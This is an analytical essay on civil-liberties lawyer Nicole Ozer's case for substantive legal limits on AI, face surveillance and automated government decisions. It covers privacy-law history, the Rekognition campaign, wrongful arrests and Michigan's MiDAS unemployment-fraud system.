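# Nicole Ozer's rights-based case for limits on AI and automated decision systems

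## Ozer's work and the argument for legal limits over procedural safeguards

Nicole Ozer is an American civil-liberties lawyer who works on privacy, surveillance and artificial intelligence. She founded the technology program of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California in 2004 and ran it until 2025. She later launched the Center for Constitutional Democracy at UC Law San Francisco. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's (EFF) announcement of her appointment, she became its executive director on 1 June 2026. EFF is a digital-rights organisation that litigates, lobbies and builds privacy software.

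Much of her work has been on state and local law. She led the campaign for the California Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 2015 (CalECPA), which requires government agencies to get a warrant before they search a device or demand emails, text messages, location records or AI prompts from a technology company. She also wrote a model law for local oversight of surveillance systems. EFF counts 25 laws inspired by it, covering more than 17 million people. She also helped lead the campaign against police use of Amazon's face recognition software.

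Ozer's main writings on these subjects date from 2024 onward. "Golden State Sword", a 2024 article in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, traces the history of California's constitutional right to privacy. *Putting People Power into US Privacy Law* (Ozer 2025), a discussion paper for the Harvard Kennedy School, extends that history to the whole country and to AI. In 2026 she co-wrote a memo advising state leaders on AI and published *People Power and Advancing Rights, Justice, and Democracy in the AI Age* in the American Federation of Teachers' magazine. The Harvard paper and the magazine article both note that the views are the author's own, so neither states ACLU or EFF policy.

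An automated decision system is software that makes or substantially shapes a decision about a person, such as whether a benefits office flags a claim as fraud. Face recognition software compares an image of a face with stored images. Phones and airport gates use it to check that people are who they claim to be, which Omri Ben-Shahar calls one-to-one verification in *Why Fear Data*. Police more often run a one-to-many search, in which they look for a match to a picture of an unknown person in a database. Face surveillance means using face recognition to identify or track people in this way, and Ozer wants the law to forbid it.

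Ozer's positions on particular systems all draw on a distinction between substantive limits and procedural safeguards. A substantive limit forbids collecting certain information, or using it in certain ways, whatever procedure anyone follows. A procedural safeguard permits the practice so long as someone completes the required steps, such as giving notice, obtaining consent or keeping records. For example, a procedural safeguard might let a shop scan customers' faces at the door if it puts up a sign, while a substantive limit would forbid the scanning even with a sign. Ozer argues that US privacy law was heading towards substantive limits around 1970, turned to procedural safeguards within a few years and has stayed with them since, and that AI law is about to repeat the mistake.

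### The turn in the 1970s

Proposals to restrict what data organisations could collect were common at the start of the computer age. At a 1968 symposium, the law professor Arthur Miller called for "controls on input" and said of some sensitive data that "we just shouldn't collect it—period!" Three years later, Senator Sam Ervin held hearings on federal data banks. Computer People for Peace, a group of computer industry workers, submitted testimony asking that collectors have to prove they needed each piece of information. The group also wanted a rule that nobody could lose a public or private service for refusing to supply personal data.

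California went furthest when its voters approved a constitutional right to privacy in November 1972, with 62.9% of the vote. The amendment only adds "privacy" to the list of inalienable rights in the state constitution. The details come from the ballot argument, in which supporters told voters that the right would stop both government and business from stockpiling unnecessary information, and that it "should be abridged only when there is compelling public need". The California Supreme Court first applied the amendment in 1975, in *White v. Davis*, after Los Angeles police had infiltrated university classes and compiled dossiers on students and professors. The court held that this was on its face a violation, and that only a compelling interest could justify it.

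Ozer calls the 1972 amendment the last truly comprehensive privacy law passed in the United States, because it binds companies as well as the state and protects personal autonomy as well as information. She attributes what happened next to the War on Drugs, Alan Westin and Willis Ware.

The War on Drugs here refers to a wider politics of crime. The 1968 Safe Streets Act and President Nixon's drug policy expanded policing and surveillance, and activists who might have pressed for new privacy law fought surveillance law instead. The effect came later in California, where three state Supreme Court justices lost their seats in 1986 after a multi-million-dollar campaign that called them soft on crime. The governor's appointments then gave the court its first conservative majority since the Great Depression. In 1994 that court decided *Hill v. NCAA*, a case about drug testing by the body that runs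 college sports. In Ozer's reading, the majority reversed the burden, so that a person complaining of an intrusion had to prove several elements before the claim could go forward, and the intruder no longer consistently had to show a compelling interest. Justice Stanley Mosk dissented, accusing his colleagues of disregarding an express right that the people had adopted.

Westin, whom some call the father of modern privacy law, warned in 1967 that officials would justify each new intrusion by pointing to some social value. By 1972, when he wrote *Databanks in a Free Society* with Michael Baker, he had come to accept widespread data collection. He wrote of a "need for data" and proposed procedures for handling it fairly. The sociologist James Rule and other critics replied that such procedures might make intrusive practices look legitimate without changing the imbalance of power.

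Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, chaired the advisory committee on automated data systems at the federal Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW). Its 1973 report set out what became known as fair information practices: openness about record systems, a right to see and correct one's own record, limits on secondary use, and accountability for the organisation that holds the data. The committee conceded that these principles gave no basis for deciding in advance which data should be recorded at all. It wanted the principles to be enforceable against both government and business, but Congress and the Ford White House settled for the Privacy Act of 1974, which bound only federal agencies and referred the private sector to a study commission with Ware as vice-chair. In 1977 that commission gave great weight to the costs of privacy for business and, in Ozer's judgement, recommended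 no meaningful protections against private companies.

Ozer sees the same pattern in the politics of AI. Business groups such as the US Chamber of Commerce promise "trustworthy" AI that will benefit everyone. They support transparency and privacy notices but oppose rules that would prohibit anything. The American Federation of Teachers article shows more clearly a further reason to think that notices will do worse this time. Ozer cites a February 2026 warning from the chief executive of Anthropic, an AI company, that AI can assemble data the government is already able to buy into a "comprehensive picture of any person's life". A notice describes one act of collection but gives the user very little information about what software will later infer from a thousand such acts combined, so nobody can give informed consent to those inferences.

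### Who has to justify what

Ozer's argument is rights-based because it starts from the person's right and requires whoever intrudes on it to prove a compelling public need. Profit for a company or convenience for an agency would not normally be enough. If the proof fails, the practice stops, even where nobody can point to a measurable injury. Cost-benefit regulation, by contrast, depends on whether a practice does more good than harm.

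Ozer argues that agreement given under unequal power does not justify anything, although companies usually defend themselves by saying that their users agreed. A person who needs a welfare payment, for example, will fill in whatever the form asks. The HEW committee discussed this problem, and Miller told it that the cost of privacy was "being unequally distributed across the nation". Ozer also cites psychological research on compliance, which finds that people underestimate how hard it is to say no, and the law professor Daniel Solove, who calls consent in privacy "a complete fiction".

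Ozer does not apply the strict test everywhere. She argues that using AI for face surveillance or for high-stakes decisions in criminal justice, immigration and policing should be "off the table". For other systems, she asks for AI impact assessments to judge whether the risks outweigh the benefits. These are written evaluations of how a system works, what evidence there is that it helps and what harm it could do. Her examples of forbidden uses mostly involve the coercive power of the state, but she offers no general rule for deciding which uses to forbid.

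CalECPA also complicates Ozer's distinction between legal limits and procedural safeguards. Her main legislative achievement is a procedural safeguard by the definitions above, since it lets officers read someone's email once a judge approves a warrant. Unlike an "I agree" button, it requires the government to make its case to an independent judge, and the person under investigation does not have to read or refuse anything. The 1972 right similarly allows an intrusion that the intruder can justify. Ozer frames her argument as substance against procedure, but much of it seems to depend on who bears the burden of proof, and a procedure can put that burden on the right party.

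### How well the history holds up

The Carr-Ryan Center published the Harvard paper without formal review, as a discussion paper meant to invite comment. Ozer worked from archives and oral history, and she documents well what people proposed and what Congress enacted. Her explanation of why the safeguards won is more tentative, and she is an advocate with a stake in the present dispute.

No transcripts of the HEW committee's final meetings survive, and Ozer acknowledges that its reasons for choosing a procedural model are unclear. She relies on a 2003 interview in which Ware, the chairman, recalled steering the members towards solutions that "could be accepted by the real world". This is decent evidence of what he wanted, but not of what persuaded the other members. Ozer's two accounts also differ on when the turning point came and who promoted the weaker model. The Harvard paper places it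 in 1972 and says the fight was lost by 1973, while the magazine article places it by the late 1970s and says business interests, not Westin and Ware, promoted the weaker model.

A larger difficulty is that Congress never enacted the HEW committee's scheme as designed. The committee wanted legally enforceable duties on companies, but Congress left companies out. The poor record of the next fifty years is therefore strong evidence against notice and consent, the thin version that businesses adopted, but weaker evidence against the full set of fair information practices. Those practices had serious defenders at the time, including Miller, who had wanted to ban some collection outright. He accepted that they would not restore equality between individual and institution, but hoped that they would be a "prophylactic structure" to keep the institution's power from growing. They also do not require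 lawmakers to predict which data will turn out to be dangerous. Even the Privacy Act, which Ozer considers inadequate from the day it passed, was useful enough in 2025 for litigants to rely on it against the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body.

Ozer presents *Hill* as a political assault on a strong right. But it also shows that a right that is strong on paper can lose much of its force in 22 years once the judges change, and any future statute with a "compelling need" test would face the same risk. She seems aware of this, since much of the paper is about building the political movement that could pass such laws and then defend them.

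### The cost of saying no

Ben-Shahar, a law professor at the University of Chicago, attacks the whole approach in draft chapters of a forthcoming book. He argues that data law wrongly focuses on protecting individuals from intrusion, when the serious harms are algorithmic discrimination, political polarisation and foreign meddling, which affect society as a whole. He also says that because data law treats data as a private matter, it gives no weight to the social benefits it blocks.

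Ben-Shahar's main example is car insurance. Some insurers offer drivers a lower premium if they agree to let an app record their speed, braking and phone use. California lets insurers track only the miles driven, even if the driver would agree to more. This is the kind of substantive limit Ozer favours. From his survey of the research, Ben-Shahar estimates that tracking cuts fatal accidents by around 30%, which would save 12,000 lives a year if every American car had it, including 1,200 in California.

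These figures are probably too high, because they extrapolate from volunteers to everyone, and people who sign up for monitoring may be the ones most ready to change how they drive. In one of the studies, total fatal accidents fell by 4.61% when 9% of policyholders switched, and Ben-Shahar infers a 51% fall among those who switched. He also supposes that they were safer drivers to begin with. If so, they caused less than 9% of the deaths, and their fatal accidents would have to have fallen by more than 51%, which is hard to believe. Still, a tenth of his national estimate would be 1,200 lives saved a year, and a defender of the ban has to say what benefit justifies forgoing that.

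The charge of misdiagnosis applies less to Ozer than to the laws she criticises, because she trusts consent forms no more than Ben-Shahar does and also writes about harm to democracy and concentrated power. As for the harm that limits might do, she could say that fewer road deaths are a compelling public need and that insurers should be allowed to prove it, which California's flat prohibition prevents. The disagreement over drivers who accept tracking for a discount is harder to resolve. If a poor household's consent is worthless because it needs the money, the law should forbid the deal. Ben-Shahar answers that forbidding it hurts the same household, because insurers then rely on credit scores, education and other ratings that have long disfavoured the poor.

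### Catastrophic risk

Ozer writes about harms from AI systems that governments and companies already use. She names surveillance, biased decisions and the concentration of wealth and power. Neither the Harvard paper nor the magazine article discusses catastrophic risk from advanced AI, such as people losing control of a highly capable system. She comes closest in the paper, where she remarks in passing that her opponents' narratives are "increasingly apocalyptic", but she does not say which ones. As head of EFF, Ozer (2026) warned in *Building Our Future Together* of a future "controlled through fear, surveillance, and centralized power" and rejected "a false choice between innovation and civil liberties".

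Ozer has had at least one chance to say more, at *How Much Should We Worry?*, an online panel the Harvard Kennedy School held on 13 October 2026 with her and the security expert Bruce Schneier, an EFF board member. There appears to be no public recording, transcript or report of what she said. Her August interview about the new job, *Techdirt Podcast Episode 453*, is available as audio, apparently without a transcript. *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI* (Alajaji, Noble and colleagues, 2026), issued in September, mentions public "anxiety about the risks of artificial intelligence", but Ozer did not sign it.

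## Face surveillance: a ban, or better accuracy and rules

Ozer argues for banning face surveillance because of two separate harms. The first comes from false matches, in which the software mistakes one person for another. These errors are more common for some groups than for others, and they have led police to arrest innocent people. The second harm would remain even if the software were perfect, because the government could then identify anyone who passed a camera and record where they went.

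She described both in a January 2019 article for USA Today about Amazon, Google and Microsoft. She wrote that face recognition could "supercharge surveillance by automating identification and tracking", and that the next generation might have to fear that the government would track them to a protest or a place of worship. Microsoft wanted to deal with this partly by notifying people about the cameras. Ozer asked what good that would do once the technology was so widespread that "nobody can opt out". Two months later she discussed the same concerns on the ACLU's podcast, in the episode *The Threat of Facial Recognition* (2019).

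*Grassroots Activists are Leading the Fight to Stop Face Recognition* (Ruane, 2021), an ACLU article that Ozer cites as joint work with Kate Ruane and Matt Cagle, states, "More accurate (or less biased) face recognition will not solve the larger, systemic problems," and asks Congress to prohibit government use. The ACLU (2019) had asked for less in testimony to a House committee two years earlier, urging a halt to police and immigration use until Congress decided which uses, if any, to allow.

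Better software addresses only the first harm. Suppose a police camera in a railway station scans 50,000 people in a day, ten of whom are on a wanted list. The software finds 90% of those ten and falsely matches 0.1% of everyone else, which gives 9 true alerts and about 50 false ones. An officer who acts on an alert will stop the wrong person about 85% of the time.

If engineers cut false matches a hundredfold, the camera would produce about one false alert every two days, and roughly 95% of its alerts would be right. But it would still scan all 50,000 people every day. A law could reduce the intrusion by making police delete every face that does not match. Even then, the police could load a different list the next day, such as people who had attended a demonstration, and the camera would identify them just as accurately.

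### The campaign against Rekognition

Amazon had been selling Rekognition, its image-analysis software, since at least November 2016, according to Privacy SOS. In May 2018 Ozer's team at the ACLU of Northern California published the results of a public-records investigation into Amazon's dealings with police. Jacob Snow, an ACLU lawyer who worked on the investigation, said in an interview for Truthdig's *Just How Dangerous Is Amazon’s Facial Recognition Program?* that Amazon was telling police they could pick out "persons of interest" in a crowd and follow individuals around a city from one camera to the next. Ozer wrote that the company had also suggested pairing the software with police body cameras.

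These records are good evidence of what Amazon hoped to sell, but weaker evidence of what police did with it. Ozer's own example of actual police use was the more ordinary practice of matching pictures against databases of arrest photos.

More than forty groups signed a first letter to Amazon that month. By January 2019 the coalition had grown to more than 85 groups, and it wrote to Amazon again, as well as to Microsoft and Google. According to the new letter to Amazon, published by Human Rights Watch (2019), more than 150,000 people had signed petitions. Ozer said in an ACLU of Northern California press release that companies could not keep pretending that a "break then fix" approach works. All three companies later stopped or paused sales to police.

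The campaign's best-known evidence is a test the ACLU ran in July 2018. Snow and his colleagues built a database of 25,000 publicly available arrest photos and used Rekognition to compare it with photos of every member of Congress. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold the user can set. The ACLU kept Amazon's default threshold of 80%. Rekognition matched 28 members of Congress to arrest photos of other people. People of colour made up about 20% of Congress but nearly 40% of those falsely matched, including the civil rights leader John Lewis.

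Amazon replied that an 80% threshold suits pictures of everyday objects and that police should use 99%. It said its own test at 99%, on more than 850,000 faces, had produced no false matches. The objection is fair if police follow that advice, but Amazon had shipped the product with the lower setting, and the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, an early customer, later told the news site Gizmodo that it used no threshold. The test at 80% therefore showed what a careless user would get from Rekognition in 2018, but did not measure the error rate under careful use.

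The racial gap in the test rests on about 11 people, too few to measure it well. Other evidence at the time pointed the same way. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported in 2018 that three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex from a photo were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and for fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. People often cite the study as if it measured errors in matching faces to identities, which is a different task. *A.I. experts question Amazon's facial recognition technology* (Metz and Singer, 2019) reported that at least 25 AI researchers signed a letter in April 2019 calling on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. These findings all concern software that companies have long since replaced.

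### City and state limits

San Francisco passed the first city ban in 2019. In her Harvard paper, Ozer puts the number of local bans at "twenty" in one place and "dozens" in another. The lower number has better support, since it comes from the June 2021 article and matches the 20 cities and counties given in a letter to Congress published by the ACLU of Northern California (2021). EFF names 17 but says its list is not comprehensive. Ozer's source for "dozens" is an ACLU campaign page, *The Fight to Stop Face Recognition Technology*, last updated in June 2023. That count may include narrower laws.

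Governments have both added and loosened limits on facial recognition. Virginia restricted local police use in 2021 and a year later replaced the restriction with guidelines that allow broad use, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States*. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020, but by 2022 critics there complained that the ban restricted police too much, and the council loosened it that July, according to Biometric Update's *Tally of facial recognition bans being overturned keeps growing*. More recently, Tonski (2026) recorded a ban on biometric surveillance in Syracuse, New York.

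The bans also differ in how people can enforce them. EFF recommends letting any community member sue over a violation. Erie County's new ordinance seems to put less emphasis on lawsuits. "We designed this to change behavior, not generate lawsuits," one of its backers, Dupre, told Next City.

The main state-level fight over face recognition has been in California. In 2019 it became the third state, after Oregon and New Hampshire, to stop police from using the technology on body-camera footage, according to MultiState. The ACLU had worked on that law, AB 1215, with Assemblyman Phil Ting. The law expired at the start of 2023, and the two split over what should replace it. Ting proposed a bill to let police use face recognition under rules, while the ACLU backed a rival bill that would have kept it out of body cameras through 2034, according to Biometric Update's *The politics of facial recognition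 in the US still swings like pendulum*.

Ozer counts it as a success that, in three consecutive legislative years, her coalition defeated bills approving police use of face surveillance. The last bill, in 2024, would have barred police from making an arrest based on a match alone. That rule directly addresses wrongful arrests, but the bill would also have given state approval to the searches, which was a reason for people most concerned about surveillance itself to oppose it. With the bill defeated, California ended 2024 with neither a statewide ban nor a statewide rule requiring corroboration.

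### The case for regulated use

Supporters of regulated use can point to how much the software has improved. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests. It found in 2018 that the best algorithms failed in 0.2% of searches for someone who was in the database, down from 4% in 2014, and leading algorithms have improved since.

NIST's 2019 study of demographic differences covered 189 algorithms. Many of them produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for African American and Asian faces as for white faces. But the gap varied widely, and some of the most accurate algorithms showed almost none in one-to-many searches. A police force that chooses its software well can therefore avoid much of the bias that NIST measured.

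The Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition in London gives some idea of how good software performs on the street. The force scans crowds and compares each face with a watchlist. It reported 962 arrests and only 10 false alerts among more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. That is about one false alert per 300,000 faces, a third of the rate for the improved system in the invented example. Eight of the ten people falsely flagged were Black, which is troubling, though the sample is small. The figures also illustrate Ozer's second harm, since the force scanned more than 3,000 faces for each arrest.

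Evidence that the technology reduces crime is more limited. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities*, compared 268 cities between 1997 and 2020 and found that homicide and other serious violence fell where police adopted face recognition. This is the best study on the supporters' side, but cities choose when to adopt, and a department that buys face recognition may also be buying other technology or changing its tactics. An earlier study by Johnson's team found that adoption was associated with wider racial gaps in arrests.

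Individual cases are easier to find. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) describes how two Miami detectives ran the FBI's pictures of rioters through Clearview, a commercial face-search app, after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Lawmakers have found such uses persuasive. In New Hampshire, a Senate committee voted unanimously against a bill to restrict government use of the technology, citing the harm to police investigations, according to the security-industry magazine SDM. The evidence still lacks a count of cases that police would not have solved by other means.

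The most defensible regulated use is probably a search, approved by a judge after a serious crime, to identify one unknown person in one picture. It requires no cameras scanning crowds. It also resembles CalECPA, the warrant law that Ozer championed, so she needs to explain why a warrant is enough for a person's email but not for a face search. One possible answer is that an email warrant names a suspect, while a face search checks everyone in the database to find one. More than half of US adults are in databases that police use for criminal investigations, according to New America's *Civil Rights Concerns Regarding Law Enforcement Use of Face Recognition Technology* (2021).

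Supporters of the software can also point out that without it, police will rely more on eyewitnesses, who also make many mistakes. A ban would prevent the arrests that begin with a false match, but nobody has shown that it would reduce wrongful arrests overall.

### Wrongful arrests

CBS News's *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. The true number is probably higher, because suspects do not always learn that software identified them. Nobody can calculate an error rate from this figure, because nobody knows how many searches police ran in the same period.

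The cases show how a false match can go uncorrected during an investigation. Dillon, the man in the CBS report, told police he had been more than 300 miles away when someone tried to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, but they gave more weight to the match. In July 2025, US Marshals arrested a Tennessee grandmother named Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children. She spent about six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*.

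High accuracy in NIST's tests does not rule out such cases. NIST's 0.2% figure describes searches for people who are in the database, and most of the test photos were good mugshots. Police often have only a blurred still from a security camera, and the culprit may not be in the database. In that case, software set to return a ranked list of the closest faces will still return one, and everyone on it will be innocent. The people at the top will also look like the culprit, so a witness who sees one of them in a line-up may well choose that person, and the police will believe they have independent confirmation.

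Something similar happened to Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested at home in front of his family in 2020 and held for 30 hours. A store security contractor had picked his photo from a line-up after seeing only the video of the theft. The city settled his lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000 and accepted new rules. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone on a face recognition match alone, or on a match followed by a line-up. They need separate evidence linking a person to the crime before they may put that person in a line-up. The city also agreed to train officers and to audit past cases in which face recognition contributed to an arrest warrant. These rules are the best model that supporters of regulated use have, because they target the actual cause of the error.

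Rules on face recognition help only if officers follow them. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. According to his complaint, department policy already treated face recognition matches only as investigative leads, and the detective did not adequately verify his identity. The detective denies wrongdoing.

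In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit go ahead, writing that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". If other courts agree, officers everywhere will have a strong reason to corroborate matches, because they could be personally liable. Another suit, against police in Reno, Nevada, concerns officers' training and their reliance on a private security system (Burt, 2026, *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*). Lawsuits compensate people after they have been to jail, but a bill New Jersey legislators are considering would limit the use of matches earlier, when police apply for an arrest warrant.

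### Police and federal agents beyond the reach of local limits

Bans are also hard to enforce. The Markup examined 17 of them in early 2021 and found police who said they could still use face recognition. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private camera network for two years, although the city's rules did not allow this, even after the council loosened them.

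Supporters of regulation can use these facts to argue that a ban leads police to search in secret, with no logs or audits. Ozer's side can answer that officers who evade a ban probably wouldn't follow a complicated set of conditions either. The New Orleans case somewhat favours Ozer's side, because police there broke a rule that already let them search for suspects in violent crimes.

Federal immigration enforcement provides the strongest evidence for the second harm, and a city ban does not bind federal agents. Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (July 2025) described agents using a border technology on protesters, activists and migrants in US streets. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection use an app called Mobile Fortify. Cox (2026) explains in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that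 an officer points a phone at a person and the app returns biographical details and whether that person is under an order of removal. Agents have used the app on US citizens, and it has made mistakes, including misidentifying one woman twice.

Cox also obtained an internal document with a plan to give a similar app to potentially more than a thousand local police agencies. The app would search hundreds of millions of images, and an ACLU lawyer who criticised the plan said the system keeps people's data for 15 years. Two weeks later, Anderson (2026) reported in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that some forces already had access.

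Ozer warned in 2019 that governments would exploit face surveillance "especially to target communities of color, religious minorities and immigrants". The warning about immigrants has held up well. Mobile Fortify's mistakes could in principle be fixed, but a flawless version would be better at identifying everyone an agent chose to scan. Supporters of regulation can reply that no strict rules governed these agents, so their conduct does not show that strict rules fail. That is true, but the government that runs the app would also write the rules.

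### What would change minds

Evidence could settle the disagreement over wrongful arrests. If audits in Detroit and elsewhere showed several years without an arrest based on a false match, the first argument for a ban would be much weaker. If departments with Detroit's rules kept jailing the wrong people, supporters of regulation would have to concede that written rules are not enough.

Concerns about tracking are harder to test because they are partly about what a future government might do. Complete search logs, open to independent auditors, would help. Searches aimed at protesters or worshippers would count heavily against regulated use. It would be some reassurance if a police force had used the software only for serious crimes, even after a change of political leadership. Supporters of regulation should also want better evidence of benefit, ideally from a rollout that randomly selects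 which districts get the software first. If crime and clearance rates did not change, there would be little to justify the intrusion.

It is less clear what evidence, if any, would change Ozer's mind, because she has not said. Under the test she takes from California's constitution, police could try to prove a compelling need for face recognition, and they could make a serious attempt by showing a large, well-measured fall in murders. But she puts face surveillance "off the table" before anyone makes that attempt.

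## Deciding whether a public agency should use AI at all

Ozer would let an agency try to make its case for using most systems other than face surveillance. In June 2026, she and Brady Hirsch, who had worked with her on an ACLU surveillance guide, explained how in *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making*, a Federation of American Scientists memo for governors, legislators and agency heads. They complain that officials ask how to use an AI system before asking why they need it and whether they should use it at all. By 2024, 59% of state and local government employees said their agency had made an AI application available to them.

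### The four steps and the banned uses

Before buying anything, the agency has to identify a specific problem by asking the people it serves. Ozer and Hirsch suggest surveys in several languages, meetings at times when working people can attend, and childcare. The agency should also ask whether people would prefer a solution without AI, and later tell them how their answers influenced the decision.

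The agency then writes an AI impact assessment and opens it to public comment. The assessment explains how the developer built the system, what information it uses, any evidence that it solves the stated problem, and what else might solve it. It also covers cost, environmental impact, harm to civil rights, and whether a person could realistically oversee the system. Vendors may not use trade secrets to prevent a meaningful review.

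The agency can go ahead only if it finds that the benefits "substantially outweigh" the potential harms. This test favours caution because the agency needs evidence of the benefits but must count harms that are only possible. It must give strong weight to the views of the people affected, especially historically marginalised groups, and publish its reasons. It must evaluate the system within two years and regularly after that, and stop using it if it no longer passes the test.

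Ozer and Hirsch would prohibit some uses of AI without applying this test: social scoring, emotion recognition, facial and other biometric surveillance, predictive policing, "family policing" (child-welfare investigations), and control over a person's life and liberty, including in criminal justice and immigration. They say many evaluations have found that the threats from these uses significantly outweigh the benefits. So the bans also seem to rest on weighing threats against benefits, but once for each category of use.

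The last item on the list is vague. Ozer and Hirsch report that 60% of people in the United States live in a jurisdiction that uses some sort of AI tool to assess defendants before trial, but they do not explain whether a risk score counts as "control" when a judge reads it and still makes the decision.

To make agencies follow the process, the Federation of American Scientists memo recommends public and private enforcement, so that people can act when an agency breaks the rules. It also recommends a public inventory of all AI systems, updated at least once a year. A governor could impose much of this by executive order, and legislators could write it into law. According to the memo, New York's 2024 LOADinG Act already prohibits state agencies from using an AI system unless an impact assessment has found it safe and free from discrimination.

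### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Ozer and Hirsch's first example of a failure is a system Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud. They write that the state abandoned the $47 million system because it had a false positive rate of 93%, then paid $20 million to settle a lawsuit and $78 million for a replacement. They are right that the system did serious harm, but several of these details need correcting.

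The software, called MiDAS, followed simple rules, which a federal judge in the Eastern District of Michigan described in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. When an employer's wage records did not match a person's claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Under the agency's rules, failing to reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post counted as intentional fraud. So did some multiple-choice answers, even when the claimant denied lying. MiDAS then demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment, and if the claimant neither appealed nor paid, it began seizing tax refunds. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, said she never saw the questionnaire. The agency billed her for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties.

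The 93% comes from a partial review of these cases. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state had re-examined 22,427 automated fraud findings and overturned 20,965 of them. The figure is therefore the share of re-examined accusations that were wrong. It is not the false positive rate, which is the share of honest claimants whom the system accuses. Calculating that rate requires knowing how many honest claimants there were. If there were a million and the system wrongly accused 34,000 of them, the false positive rate would be 3.4%, even if nearly all of the accusations were wrong.

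The Michigan Talent Investment Agency published a fuller count in August 2017, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The unemployment agency had reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings made by computer alone, or about 34,000, and 44% of the 22,589 in which the computer referred the case to an investigator. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. MiDAS was therefore better at finding overpayments than the 93% figure suggests, but it could not judge intent, which distinguishes fraud from other overpayments.

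The 44% also shows that adding a human is not enough. Staff could apply the same rules as the computer, and some errors came from agency policy. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of reversals in an interim review of cases with staff involvement to averaging wages over a quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks. The agency reversed fraud findings based on these averages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so some reversals may reflect missing proof rather than innocence.

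After the errors in MiDAS came to light, Michigan stopped the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 but kept the software, with staff verifying fraud findings, according to Government Technology. The replacement went live only on 9 November 2026 (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*).

The $78 million was the projected cost of a ten-year contract for the entire benefits system. In the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace UIA's aging computer system* (2022), officials gave the old system's ageing architecture as the reason for the contract, so the state might have spent much of this money anyway. Even the cost of building MiDAS is uncertain, since Bridge Michigan puts it at $52 million. The costs that clearly follow from the false accusations are the $20 million settlement and the more than $20.8 million that the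 state was refunding in 2017, which Ozer and Hirsch leave out.

### Would the four steps have stopped it?

The official aim of MiDAS was to "increase timeliness and quality" in fraud decisions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020). If the agency had consulted laid-off workers first, the workers would probably have asked for something else, such as faster payments and letters they could understand.

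The impact assessment would have had the best chance of preventing the harm. CSG, a consulting firm working for the agency, had advised that the software should only recommend decisions and that an examiner should review them. It had also pointed out that claimants might think the questionnaire was voluntary. The agency's new form did not warn them that failing to answer would count as fraud. An advocate for the unemployed who read an honest description of these rules would have spotted the problem quickly. But the agency bought off-the-shelf software and supplied its own rules, so an assessment completed before the purchase could have missed them. Ozer and Hirsch's process would work better if agencies also had to reassess a system whenever they changed its rules.

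An agency that counted penalties as a benefit, without checking whether the accusations were true, could have wrongly judged MiDAS a great success. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that a fund holding penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. Legislators took $10 million of it to help balance the budget.

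The two-year review would have come too late, because the state began making automatic decisions in October 2013 and stopped after 22 months. The state could have had an earlier warning from appeals, since the state auditor found that only 8% of appeals over computer-determined fraud upheld the finding. For a system that can take people's wages, a review after three months would make more sense.

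None of the proposed prohibitions clearly covers a system like MiDAS, because unemployment benefits are not usually a matter of "life and liberty". Michigan's legislature eventually set its own substantive limit by banning fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. This simple rule would have prevented the worst of the harm without any consultation or weighing, though the 44% reversal rate suggests that many errors would have remained.

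### From police cameras to all of government

The idea of asking first whether an agency should use a technology at all comes from Ozer's work on police surveillance. She co-wrote an early report in which the ACLU's California affiliates criticised the spread of public video cameras, and told Security Systems News that the aim was to help residents and officials make "really informed decisions". According to the ACLU of Southern California, the affiliates later found that California communities had spent more than $60 million on surveillance technology, mostly without public debate. In 2014 they published a model ordinance. Laws of this kind require police to explain a proposed technology publicly and get approval from elected officials, usually a city council, before acquiring it.

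Ozer, Hirsch and Matt Cagle wrote the third edition of the accompanying guide, the ACLU of Northern California's *Seeing Through Surveillance*, published in July 2024. It already contained most of the 2026 process. Communities first define a problem and look for alternatives, and the police department then writes a "surveillance impact report" with evidence of effectiveness, costs and risks to civil liberties. The 2026 memo extends this process from police equipment to any AI system that could affect people's rights, opportunities, well-being or safety.

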